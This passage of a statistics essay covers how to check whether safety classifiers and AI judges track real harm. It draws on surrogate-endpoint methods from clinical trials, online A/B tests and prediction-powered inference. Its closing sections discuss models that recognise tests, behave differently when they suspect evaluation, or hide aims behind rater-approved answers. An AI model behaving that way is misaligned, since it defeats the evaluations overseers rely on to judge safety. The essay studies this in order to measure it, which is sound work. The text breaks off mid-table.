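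Whether developers should train on the test to produce a safe model therefore depends on numbers they rarely know. The case for keeping the test out of training is clearer when the goal is to measure safety. In the example where training on the test works well, passing it raises the probability that a model is safe only from 80% to 81%. Developers would need other evidence that 80% of the models are safe, because the test they trained on can't provide it.

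A developer with several indicators can train on some and reserve others, as Chen and colleagues did. The reserved measures are useful only if their errors differ from those of the measures used in training. A second toxicity classifier trained on the same comments as the first would probably share many of its blind spots. Reserved measures also become less reliable when a team uses them to make decisions. If a team picks the best of five versions by a reserved score, the expected score of the chosen version is about 1.2 standard deviations better than average. If that score's correlation with the target is 0.6, as in the earlier example, the expected gain in the target is only 0.7 standard deviations.

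## Evidence from many past interventions

A comparison of two model versions gives one effect on the score and, if someone labels the responses, one effect on the target. To predict the next intervention's effect on the target from that single pair, a team must assume that the ratio of the two effects is constant. Molenberghs describes this as fitting a line through the origin based on one point. A team with records of many past interventions can check whether the ratio holds. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues turned this check into a method for clinical trials in 2000, and *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) sets out its mathematics.

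### Two kinds of R-squared

The simplest version of the method has two stages. Investigators first estimate each trial's effect on the surrogate, ΔS, and its effect on the outcome, ΔY. They then fit a line through these pairs, usually giving larger trials more weight:

ΔY = a + b × ΔS + error

Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in ΔY across trials that the line accounts for. Individual-level R² is the squared correlation between S and Y across patients, after subtracting the treatment group's averages from each patient's values. Both range from 0 to 1.

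An invented dataset shows how much they can differ. An AI judge and human raters both grade responses for harm, with higher grades for more harmful responses. Each version of the model gives three responses.

| Intervention | Judge's grades | Human grades | Effect on judge's mean | Effect on human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | – | – |
| A | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | −1 | −1 |
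| B | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | −2 | −3 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | −3 | −3 |
| D | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | −4 | −1 |

Within every version, the judge ranks the responses exactly as people do, and individual-level R² is 1, but trial-level R² is 0. Intervention D lowers the judge's grades four times as much as A does, even though people see the same improvement from both.

A judge can also predict how interventions change the mean human grade without predicting the grades of individual responses. Suppose people grade the three original responses 7, 4 and 7, the judge grades them 5, 6 and 7, and the same pattern recurs in every version. Suppose also that each intervention changes the human mean and the judge's mean by the same amount. Individual-level R² is then 0 and trial-level R² is 1. Such a judge would be excellent for comparing training methods, though useless for filtering responses.

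Real surrogates are less extreme. Molenberghs reports a trial-level R² of 0.94 and an individual-level R² of 0.89 for progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in ovarian cancer. In advanced colorectal cancer, both are 0.57. In the macular degeneration trial discussed earlier, researchers treated each of 36 treatment centres as a small trial. Sight at six months had a trial-level R² of 0.69 and an individual-level R² of 0.48 as a surrogate for sight at one year. When they reduced both measurements to yes or no, the trial-level R² fell to 0.38. The confidence intervals overlap, but the fall is a reason to keep a classifier's full scores as well as its flags.

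### Predicting an eleventh intervention

For a classifier, the "trials" are past interventions that have both scores and trusted labels. Suppose a team has ten of them, all tested on samples of the same size. The table shows how many percentage points each share fell, so larger numbers are better.

| Intervention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
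| Fall in flagged share | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Fall in harmful share | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.8 and happens to pass through the origin. The trial-level R² is 0.72, and the points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.72.

An eleventh intervention cuts the flagged share by 7 points, from 21% to 14%, and nobody has labelled its responses. The line predicts a 5.6-point fall in harm, and the 95% prediction interval is

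5.6 ± 2.31 × 1.72 × √(1 + 1/10 + (7 − 5)²/96) = 5.6 ± 4.2

The multiplier 2.31 comes from the t distribution for a line fitted to ten points. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new intervention's departure from the line, the 1/10 for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The past falls in flags average 5 points, and their squared deviations from that average add up to 96. The interval runs from 1.4 to 9.8 points, so the team can say with some confidence that harm fell but can say little about how much.

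The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which this interval excludes zero. Here it is a drop in flags of about 5.2 points, and only four of the ten past interventions achieved a drop that large. Even if the team knew the line and the scatter exactly, the threshold would still be 4.2 points, because interventions with the same effect on flags differ in their effect on harm. Molenberghs and colleagues recommend comparing the threshold with the effects that past treatments achieved. If hardly any treatment reaches the threshold, the surrogate is of little use, even if its R² is high.

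The fine-tuning that made a model polite also cut flags by 7 points but did not reduce harm, and a reduction of zero lies outside the interval. The calculation is correct for interventions like the ten in the table, and a change of tone may not be like them.

### Noise, small numbers and missing failures

The effects in the table are estimates. If the team labelled 1,000 responses from each version and about 15% were harmful, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the scatter around the line. The true effects might therefore lie much closer to a line than the estimates do, in which case 0.72 understates the trial-level R².

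Noise can also make a surrogate look better than it is. When flags and labels come from the same responses, a sample that happens to contain more harmful responses will also contain more flags. If the correlation between flags and labels on single responses is 0.8, ten interventions that change nothing will tend to show a trial-level R² of around 0.64 purely because of shared sampling error. A team can avoid this by measuring flags and labels on separate sets of responses. It can also estimate the shared error and remove it, as *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) does for experiments at Google.

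There are usually too few trials for a precise estimate. With the same scatter, the interval at an average fall in flags is ±4.2 points with ten interventions, ±6.0 with five and ±25 with three. R² is just as unstable. In one colorectal cancer analysis that Molenberghs lists, trial-level R² was 0.75, with a confidence interval from 0 to 1.

Statisticians with few trials sometimes split them into smaller units. Molenberghs and colleagues had five schizophrenia trials run by 176 investigators. They got consistently higher R² values when they treated each trial as a data point than when they treated each investigator as one, and they warn that a regression on five points may be too optimistic. A team could split one intervention's results by type of prompt. This would show whether the relation between score changes and behavior changes holds across prompts, but it would add no evidence about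 other interventions.

The record may also leave out failures. If the team in the example had never written up interventions 2 and 4, which barely reduced harm, the line through the other eight would predict a 2.4-point fall in harm for an intervention that cuts flags by 2 points, compared with 1.6 points for the line through all ten. Researchers have an obvious reason to prefer publishing safety methods that worked. In other fields the bias can go the other way, because cases where a surrogate pointed in the wrong direction are interesting to report.

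### Choosing or building the surrogate

A team with past interventions on file can use them to choose between classifiers. Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a surrogate as the correlation between its estimated effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the outcome:

quality = (correlation between true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on the surrogate)

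Suppose the true effects on each of two classifiers' scores vary across interventions with a standard deviation of 3 points. One is an AI judge whose true effects have a correlation of 0.9 with harm, but the team's budget covers only 100 responses per version. With about 15% of responses flagged, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the judge's quality is 0.46. The other is a cheap text classifier with a correlation of 0.7, which has a quality of 0.69 when run on 10,000 responses per version. If the judge could be run on 2,000 responses per version, its quality would rise to 0.84, so which classifier is better depends on the sample size.

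Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several metrics into one, with weights that depend on the noise in the new experiment. The combined metrics compared favourably with several simpler ones on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system.

When many classifiers are tested, some may appear to track harm by chance. If interventions' effects on a classifier's score are unrelated to their effects on harm, a sample of five interventions will still show a positive relation with R² above 0.5 about 9% of the time. With 20 such classifiers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds this threshold is 85% with five interventions and about 20% with ten. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, search a much larger set, thousands of genes whose activity might stand in for the response to a flu vaccine. They recommend choosing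 surrogates on one set of data and evaluating them on another. They also prefer prediction intervals to confidence intervals for the average, because a surrogate that is right on average can be badly wrong in the next trial.

A surrogate can also combine several measurements. The usual method is to regress the outcome on them, which finds whatever accompanies bad outcomes, whether or not changing it helps. Suppose hostile prompts make a model produce both insults and dangerous instructions. A regression over all prompts will then give insults a large weight, and fine-tuning that removes only the insults will seem to make the model less dangerous.

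Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, train a surrogate to reproduce effects instead. They look for a function f of the measurements taken after treatment that minimizes

average over x of [effect on Y given x − effect on f(S) given x]²

where x stands for traits recorded before treatment. Their best method first learns to predict the outcome from both x and S. It then simulates each person's measurements with and without treatment, and picks the f whose change best matches the change in the predicted outcome. In the example, x would be the hostility of the prompt. Among equally hostile prompts, insults may reveal nothing about dangerous instructions, and f would then give them little weight.

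In a simulation with a true average effect of 18.54, the method's average error was 0.03, compared with 1.63 for ordinary linear regression. The researchers also tested it on a trial of an early childhood programme for premature babies, using measurements up to age two to predict the effect on IQ at three. The programme raised IQ by 6.47 points in the held-out test data. The new method was off by 1.35 points on average and linear regression by 1.98, but the intervals around these errors are wide and overlap almost entirely. Every method tested correctly predicted a benefit.

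The training and test data came from the same trial, so the experiment does not show whether f would work for another programme. The method also assumes that the outcome is independent of treatment given x and S (a version of the fourth Prentice criterion) and that the relation learned in the old data holds in the new data. If no measurement in S reflects dangerous instructions in polite language, training on effects can't supply that information.

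### What online experiments show

Internet companies have far more past experiments than drug regulators or AI safety teams. They typically need to use a test that lasts a week or two to predict how a change will affect users months later.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tested a surrogate index, a formula that predicts a long-term outcome from early measurements, on 1,098 modified versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. The index used data from each user's first 14 days to predict the outcome's daily average over 63 days. Statistical conclusions based on the index matched those based on the full 63 days about 95% of the time.

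That figure overstates how well the index performs, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, and a rule that always reported "no effect" would have matched those. The index identified 65% of the changes that were significantly beneficial at 63 days. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% were significantly beneficial at 63 days and none were significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the missed benefits, and that the shorter tests could increase its testing capacity up to fourfold. Because that added capacity could more than cover the extra tests, Netflix should use the surrogate.

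The result offers only limited encouragement for classifiers. Some agreement is guaranteed because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, but classifiers don't have this guarantee because the trusted label doesn't include their scores.

Other companies report similar experience. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. Participants largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, and that published accounts exaggerate how often they do. Microsoft researchers had looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, but could not find one.

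The exceptions fall into recognizable groups, including pricing, aggressive selling in games, and changes to how a platform judges the quality of content. Facebook once switched off several ranking rules, including those against clickbait and low-quality advertising sites, for a random group of users. A month later these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

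Averaging over all experiments would hide this pattern. A platform that knew only that reversals are rare would trust a short test of a clickbait rule as much as a short test of a new button. The workshop participants thought it right for decision-makers to adjust a surrogate's estimate when they know how an experiment differs from earlier ones.

Participants also generally preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from observing which users stay. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, observational methods often gave inaccurate estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. But learning surrogates from experiments requires a large, representative set of long experiments, which few platforms have.

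### When the new intervention is unlike the old ones

Every prediction in this section depends on the assumption that the new intervention is drawn from the same population as the past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this assumption strong, but defend it in their own case because tests on Google's experiments found no significant evidence against it. The assumption is much harder to defend in AI safety, where researchers keep inventing new kinds of intervention. For instance, the detoxification experiments of Welbl and colleagues cover data filters, output filters and one steering method, so a model trained directly against the classifier's score would not belong to the same population.

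Statisticians have tried to relax the assumption. Hsiao and colleagues' resilience method alters the curves relating outcome to surrogate. They applied it to two HIV trials that each compared three drugs with two. The earlier trial had recorded both CD4 counts and viral load, and they used only CD4 counts from the later one. With moderate alterations, 1.4% of the simulated effects on viral load were harmful, and the share passed 10% with much larger ones.

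With several past studies, investigators can estimate how much the curves vary instead of assuming a value. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, did this by treating the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study. They held back two psychiatrists and used a short rating scale for schizophrenia to predict the results on a longer one. For one psychiatrist, the experimental drug had done better than the comparison drug on the short scale but worse on the long one, and the estimated probability of harm was 0.15. For the other, the experimental drug had done better on both scales, and the estimate was 0.02. The estimate was correctly higher for the first psychiatrist, but both estimates have standard errors above 0.3, so the difference could easily be chance. Since all 28 psychiatrists compared the same two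 drugs, the data also can't be used to estimate how the curves change for a different drug.

Liu and colleagues' method guards against the least favourable pairing of treated and untreated results, and also adjusts for differences between the patients in two trials. They measured how well the change in kidney function after 18 months stands in for the change after two years. For the same target trial, their measure of the surrogate's value was 0.60 using data from one earlier trial, 0.28 using another and zero using a third. The standard errors are between 0.18 and 0.27, so some of the spread is noise. But a researcher with only one of these earlier trials would have had no warning that another might produce a different result.

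The adjustment assumes that patients with the same recorded traits respond alike in both trials. For language models, an equivalent adjustment would help when the mix of prompts changes, but not when a model answers the same prompts in a new style.

A more direct check is to leave out one kind of intervention at a time. If the ten interventions in the example were four data filters, three steering methods and three rounds of fine-tuning, the team could fit the line to the filters and steering methods, then check whether the prediction intervals contain the fine-tuning results. If they don't, that would show that the line does not carry over between kinds of intervention. Finding that they do is weaker evidence that it carries over, because a new kind may differ from these three more than they differ from one another.

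The team can also widen the interval to allow for differences between kinds of intervention. If the line shifts up or down from one kind to another with a standard deviation of 2 points, then for a 7-point fall in flags, the interval for the fall in harm runs from about −0.7 to 11.9 points instead of from 1.4 to 9.8. The team can then no longer rule out that harm stayed the same or rose slightly. The 2-point figure would be little better than a guess, because ten interventions of three kinds give only three observations of how kinds differ. For a new kind of intervention, a few hundred trusted labels on the responses it produces would usually help more than another ten interventions of the old kinds.

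## Checking each intervention with a small sample of trusted labels

If a team labels a random sample of responses from every model version it compares, it doesn't have to assume that a new intervention resembles past ones. The classifier still scores every response, but it doesn't have to be a valid surrogate, because the team can use the labels to estimate how far off its scores are for each version.

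### Building the estimate

Estimating the harmful share for one version takes five steps:

1. Run the classifier on all of the version's responses.
2. Draw a random sample of those responses and get trusted labels for them.
3. Learn a function f(S, X) from labelled responses. It gives the expected label for a response with score S and other features X, such as length.
4. Average f(S, X) over all of the version's responses.
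5. Average Y − f(S, X) over the labelled sample, and add this mean residual to the result of step 4.

In symbols,

estimated harmful share = mean of f(S, X) over all responses + mean of [Y − f(S, X)] over labelled responses

The simplest f is a table of averages, such as the old version's share of harmful responses among those flagged (0.905) and those not flagged (0.013). The average of this f over 10,000 responses from the polite version is again 0.138. Suppose the team labels 500 of these responses at random and finds 100 harmful ones, while f predicted 69. The mean residual is 31/500 = 0.062. Adding it to 0.138 gives a corrected estimate of 0.200, which is the true share.

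The 95% interval around this estimate is ±0.027. With the 500 labels alone it would be ±0.035, so using the classifier reduces the number of labels needed by about 40%. On the old version, where the classifier predicts harm better, the classifier and 500 labels together give ±0.016. If fine-tuning makes the classifier worse, the interval widens, but the estimate stays unbiased.

The residuals have to come from labels that were not used to train f. If f memorized the labelled responses, every residual would be zero and step 5 would correct nothing. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labels into several parts, train f on all but one part, compute residuals on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. They found this consistently more powerful than permanently setting some labels aside for training.

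### What a level and a difference require

Write r₀ and r₁ for the true mean residuals of the old and new versions. If the team skips step 5 and relies on f alone, its errors are

true level − estimated level = r₀ for the old version, r₁ for the new one

true difference − estimated difference = r₁ − r₀

An estimated level is therefore unbiased only if the mean residual is zero, but an estimated difference is unbiased whenever the two mean residuals are equal. If f predicts 15% and 9% harmful responses when the true shares are 20% and 14%, both levels are wrong but the 6-point fall is right. For the polite model, r₀ is 0 and r₁ is 0.062, so the share predicted by f falls by 6.2 points even though the true share doesn't change.

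Dean and colleagues rely on the same cancellation when they estimate a treatment's effect as the change in a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from before the treatment to after it. In their simulations, a model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether its errors canceled. Two predictors explained almost the same share of the variation in outcomes (R² of about 0.51), but the estimated effect was off by 0.01 with the predictor that precisely measured the trait the treatment changed, and by 0.53 with the one that measured it poorly. Adding true outcomes for 5% of the simulated patients cut the larger error to 0.03, with an interval 29% narrower than those outcomes alone would have given.

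Dean and colleagues also tried the method on breast cancer patients taking anthracyclines (644 patients) or trastuzumab (195), drugs that can damage the heart in different ways. The uncorrected predictions did better for anthracyclines than for trastuzumab. After correction with known outcomes for half the patients, the results for both drugs were consistent with a conventional analysis that used patients on other treatments as controls. That analysis was not randomized, so the agreement is only moderate evidence that the corrected estimates are right.

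### The assumptions of three related methods

Susan Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index, the average of f(S, X) in each arm of an experiment, where f is learned from another dataset that includes the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind it. Treatment assignment must be unconfounded, which holds when both model versions answer the same prompts. The outcome must not depend on the treatment once S and X are known, which is the fourth Prentice criterion with added features. Finally, S and X must predict the outcome the same way in both datasets. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) relies on a similar assumption to estimate how common a kind of content is in a new dataset.

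Sigerson and colleagues report that practitioners also use the name more loosely, even for a short-term effect multiplied by a conversion factor. For a classifier, the equivalent would be multiplying a fall in flags by a constant to estimate the fall in harm.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for disease screening, works backwards from the flagged share:

harmful share = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

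The formula is reliable only if its error rates apply to the responses under test. The classifier flags 14% of the polite version's responses. With the old version's true-positive rate of 95% and false-positive rate of 2.5%, the formula estimates that 12.4% are harmful. With the polite version's own true-positive rate of 60%, it gives the correct figure of 20%.

Prediction-powered inference is the closest to the five steps above. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the predictions of an existing model as f and prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid whatever the model's quality. The labelled cases must be a random sample of the cases under study. Their original intervals could be wider than those from the labels alone if the predictions were poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ:

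estimate = mean label + λ × (mean prediction over all cases − mean prediction over labelled cases)

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the predictions.

| Method | What the labels supply | What must be true of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index | The relation of the outcome to S and X in other data | The same relation holds |
| Rogan–Gladen with reused rates | The classifier's error rates on other responses | Both error rates are the same |
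| Prediction-powered inference | The average error on the new version's responses | The labels are a random sample of those responses |

Only prediction-powered inference needs new labels for every version, and because of those labels it needs no assumption about how the intervention affects the classifier. It is also usually more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no labels and verdicts, the best choice of λ is as precise in large samples as learning f, and that the Rogan–Gladen correction is always less precise unless the judge is perfect. They compared the methods on people's preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using about 40 to 50 labels per comparison. The 90% intervals for the share of wins were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the best methods and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen,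 which covers most of the range from 0 to 1.

Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of positive cases in the labelled set from 30% to 70% while the share in the test set stayed at about 51%. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points, while their own conversion was off by as much as 14 points. A team with an old or deliberately balanced set of labels therefore has a reason to use Rogan–Gladen, if it has evidence that the error rates are stable.

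Without that evidence, the correction can make the estimate worse. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the raw marks already put the more accurate model, Gemma, about 12 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave intervals about 100 points wide, too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true value of 4.8. The four analyses share much of their data, so one unlucky sample could explain all three misses, even though random sampling makes the estimate right on average.

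### Tests on real systems

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models. They used five model configurations: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a configuration that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano scored the quality of every answer. GPT-5 also provided a trusted label for every answer, so the researchers could check estimates made with only some of the labels against the full set.

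Correcting the judge's scores mattered much more for estimating average scores than for ranking configurations. The 95% intervals computed from raw scores never contained the true average, while about 95% of those computed with the conversion f and the mean residual did. The raw intervals missed because the judge grades more generously than GPT-5, and using thousands of prompts made the intervals narrow. The raw scores still put 91% of pairs of configurations in the right order, and a conversion that included response length raised this to 94%.

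The intervals also need to account for uncertainty about f. Those that treated f as exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. To reach 95%, Landesberg and Narayan relearned f on thousands of resampled datasets and included the resulting variation in the interval.

They learned f on the original configuration and reused it for the others. Three configurations passed a test for a mean residual of zero. The converted scores overrated the unhelpful configuration, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it still came last, so the error did not affect the ranking.

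The test clearly detects a failure this large, but safety teams usually care about smaller ones. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per configuration. In their public data, the trusted labels have a standard deviation of 0.227 and a correlation of 0.39 with the judge's scores, which leaves a residual standard deviation of about 0.21. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.08 with 50 labels, or 0.04 with 200. A configuration could therefore pass the test and still have a bias as large as the effect of a typical intervention.

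Sood (2026) reanalyses the public data in *From Scores to Signs* and argues that judges are better at comparing answers than at measuring their quality. The judge gave 61% of the labelled answers a score of exactly 0.85. When it gave two answers different scores, it agreed with GPT-5 about which was better 73.6% of the time. For answers to the same prompt from different configurations, agreement rose to 84.6%.

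That last figure is weak support for using judges to compare similar models. It comes from 26 pairs. The judge got all 18 pairs involving the unhelpful configuration right, but only four of the other eight, and it gave equal scores in another 23 pairs. Comparisons also can't show whether a model meets an absolute safety limit, as Sood acknowledges.

Pinterest reuses one set of labels across many A/B tests. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, sort items into ten groups by a classifier's score and use a language model's labels to estimate what share of each group belongs to a given category. For each arm of a test, they only need to count how often users saw items from each group.

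Pinterest checked the reused labels against fresh ones in two experiments. When it changed only the look of an icon, neither method found a significant change. When it filtered out high-scoring items in two categories, both methods found a reduction, but the reused labels overstated it. They showed drops of 1.03 and 0.49 points, while the fresh labels showed drops of 0.70 and 0.31. Some of the gap may be due to chance. The recommendation system may also have replaced the filtered items with similar ones that the classifier scored too low, making the category more common in the low-scoring groups. Pinterest altered the published figures for confidentiality, so they are better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

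### How many labels a check needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a mean residual of size δ in one version, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

labels, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. For the polite model, σ is about 0.3. Detecting a bias of 0.02 then takes 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004 = 1,764 labels. To detect a difference of the same size between two versions' mean residuals, the team needs twice as many labels from each version.

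| Bias to detect | Labels to test one version | Labels per version to compare two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71 | 142 |
| 0.05 | 283 | 565 |
| 0.02 | 1,764 | 3,528 |
| 0.01 | 7,056 | 14,112 |

Detecting the polite model's bias of 0.062 would take only about 184 labels. If the team labels both versions' responses to the same prompts, and the residuals correlate at 0.5 across versions, the numbers in the last column halve.

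At the prices Landesberg and Narayan paid for GPT-5, 1,764 labels cost about $4. A person who needs three minutes per response would take 88 hours to label the same number. If the scores and residuals vary about equally, the most efficient share of responses to label is the square root of the ratio of a score's cost to a label's cost. That share is a quarter of responses when a label costs 16 times as much as a score, and 1% when it costs 10,000 times as much.

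A team that has labels from every version should add the mean residual whether or not it is statistically significant. With 200 labels and a true bias of 0.02, a significance test would miss the bias about 84% of the time, and a team that added the mean residual only when it was significant would then leave the bias in the estimate. The test is more useful for deciding whether to reuse f on a later version without new labels.

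To prove that harm is below a limit, the estimate has to be below that limit by some margin. Feng and colleagues convert the limit on harm into a limit on flags, then make it stricter to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the limit is 10% harmful responses, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, estimated from 500 labels of which 50 are harmful. With 10,000 judged responses, the estimated harmful share has to be below 7.9% to pass. With the 500 labels alone, it would have to be below 7.8%, so the judge's verdicts hardly help. Adding the mean residual to the average of f would raise the threshold to about 8.5%. Feng and colleagues accept less statistical power than prediction-powered inference offers because their method shows what kinds of error the judge makes.

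### Subgroups, tails and rare harms

A mean residual of zero can hide large errors that cancel. Suppose half of the prompts are about medicine and half about weapons, and f predicts 10 points too much harm for medicine and 10 points too little for weapons. The overall estimate is then right. But if 80% of real users' prompts are about medicine and 20% about weapons, the same f overstates harm in their conversations by 6 points.

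Landesberg and Narayan suggest sorting responses into ten groups by score and checking the mean residual in each. This can reveal errors among the highest-scoring responses that the overall average hides, but it needs many more labels. With 1,764 labels, we can detect an overall bias of 0.02, but if we divide them among ten groups, the bias in a group must be about 0.06 for us to detect it. Running ten separate tests at the 5% level also gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. It makes sense to choose the few most important groups in advance and label more responses from those.

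A new version may also produce scores outside the range that f was learned on. Landesberg and Narayan's f is flat beyond that range, so it assigns the most extreme responses the same value as the worst ones within it. They advise against reporting a level until someone has labelled responses in the new range.

Random sampling works badly for rare harms. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,764 contains about two harmful responses on average and has a 17% chance of containing none. A team can instead sample suspicious responses more heavily and weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Xu and colleagues describe a version of this in which an item's chance of selection can depend on both its score and how many people see it.

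Suppose a version produces 100,000 responses. The classifier flags 1,000, of which 60 are harmful, and misses another 40 harmful ones among the 99,000 unflagged. The team labels 500 flagged responses and finds about 30 harmful, which gives a good estimate of the 60 harmful responses in the flagged group. It also labels 1,500 unflagged responses, each representing 66 unflagged responses. There is a 55% chance that none of these 1,500 is harmful, in which case the team would estimate that the classifier missed nothing, even though finding none in 1,500 is compatible with nearly 200 missed harmful responses.

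Targeting by the classifier's own score cannot solve this. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with customer-service-style transaction agents, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction fails too, because a flagged share of zero gives an estimate of zero or less. To find harm that the classifier misses, a team needs a signal whose errors differ from the classifier's, such as user complaints or a second classifier. The team can sample heavily where that signal is high, as long as every other response still has some chance of being selected.

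### Errors in the trusted labels

One objection is that the trusted label is itself only a proxy. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the labels come from GPT-5, and Pinterest's also come from a language model. Lee and colleagues use human labels but assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. The mean residual corrects the classifier's errors relative to the label, but not errors in the label itself.

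Suppose human raters miss 10% of the old version's harmful responses and 25% of the polite version's, because politeness misleads them too. Both versions produce 200 harmful responses per 1,000, but the raters find 180 and 150. Even if the correction matches the raters' labels perfectly, the team will report a 3-point fall in harm that did not happen. That error is still smaller than the 7-point fall in flags. Imperfect labels are useful as long as their errors differ less between the versions than the classifier's errors do.

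The residuals can't confirm this if the classifier and the labels share a bias. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 come from the same company and may favor similar styles. A change in style could then add the same error to both and leave the mean residual at zero, so the three configurations that passed Landesberg and Narayan's test may have passed partly for this reason. Their separate result on self-grading shows that such preferences exist. GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers to coding problems by 0.065 when the researchers checked them by running the code.

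Some errors in the labels are easier to control. Hiding which model version produced a response keeps raters from favouring the one they expect to be safer, although a change in style may still reveal the version. Having several people rate each response reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

A team can also apply the five steps a second time. It might score 100,000 responses with a classifier, label 5,000 of them with a stronger model, and have experts label 300 of those 5,000. The team then uses the average difference between the experts' labels and the stronger model's labels to correct the stronger model's labels, just as it uses those labels to correct the classifier's scores. With 300 expert labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.3, the correction from the experts' labels has a 95% interval of about ±0.034, and the final estimate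 can't be more precise than that however many responses the stronger model labels.

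## When the target cannot be labelled

Trusted labels can correct a classifier because a rater can read a response and decide whether it is harmful. For some targets, reading the response isn't enough. A team may want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it, but the raters see only its responses to tests. A severe act may happen once in millions of tasks, so a labelled sample will almost never contain one. A model may also have a hidden aim, and it could help hide that aim by giving responses that raters approve of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, treats misalignment as a latent property of a model's computation. Such a computation "need not be observable", in the wording that the blogger thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

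With targets like these, the trusted label is itself a surrogate, and the inference has two links:

classifier score (S) → trusted label on a test response (L) → behavior in use (Y)

The arrows here stand for inferences, not causes. Labelling a random sample of each version's test responses justifies the first inference. It provides no evidence about the second, however many responses the team labels, because every label describes behavior in a test. For the second inference, the team needs to know whether the model recognizes its tests, how its behavior changes when it does, and what it has done in real use.

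### Two good links can make a useless chain

Suppose that across many interventions, effects on S have a correlation of r₁ with effects on L, and effects on L have a correlation of r₂ with effects on Y. The correlation between effects on S and effects on Y can then lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If both correlations are 0.7, the correlation between S and Y is 0.49 ± 0.51, or anywhere from −0.02 to 1. It equals their product, 0.49, only if S has no linear relation to Y beyond what L accounts for, and we can't tell from the two correlations whether that is true.

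The chain can fail in a simple case. Suppose interventions change the labelled harm on tests, L, by changing both the model's disposition to do harm and how often it recognizes a test. These two changes are uncorrelated and contribute equally to the variation in L. Suppose also that the classifier responds only to the wary tone of a model that has recognized a test, while behavior in use depends only on disposition. Then L has a correlation of 0.71 with both the classifier's score and behavior in use, but the correlation between the score and behavior in use is zero.

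The ends of a two-link chain with correlations r₁ and r₂ are certain to be positively correlated only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. Two links of 0.9 guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62 between the ends, but a third link of 0.9 lowers that minimum to 0.22. Using a stronger model instead of experts to supply the labels, for example, adds a third link.

### When the model suspects a test

Training can make a model behave better in tests by changing its conduct or by making it more suspicious. In this invented example, it only makes the model more suspicious:

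| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
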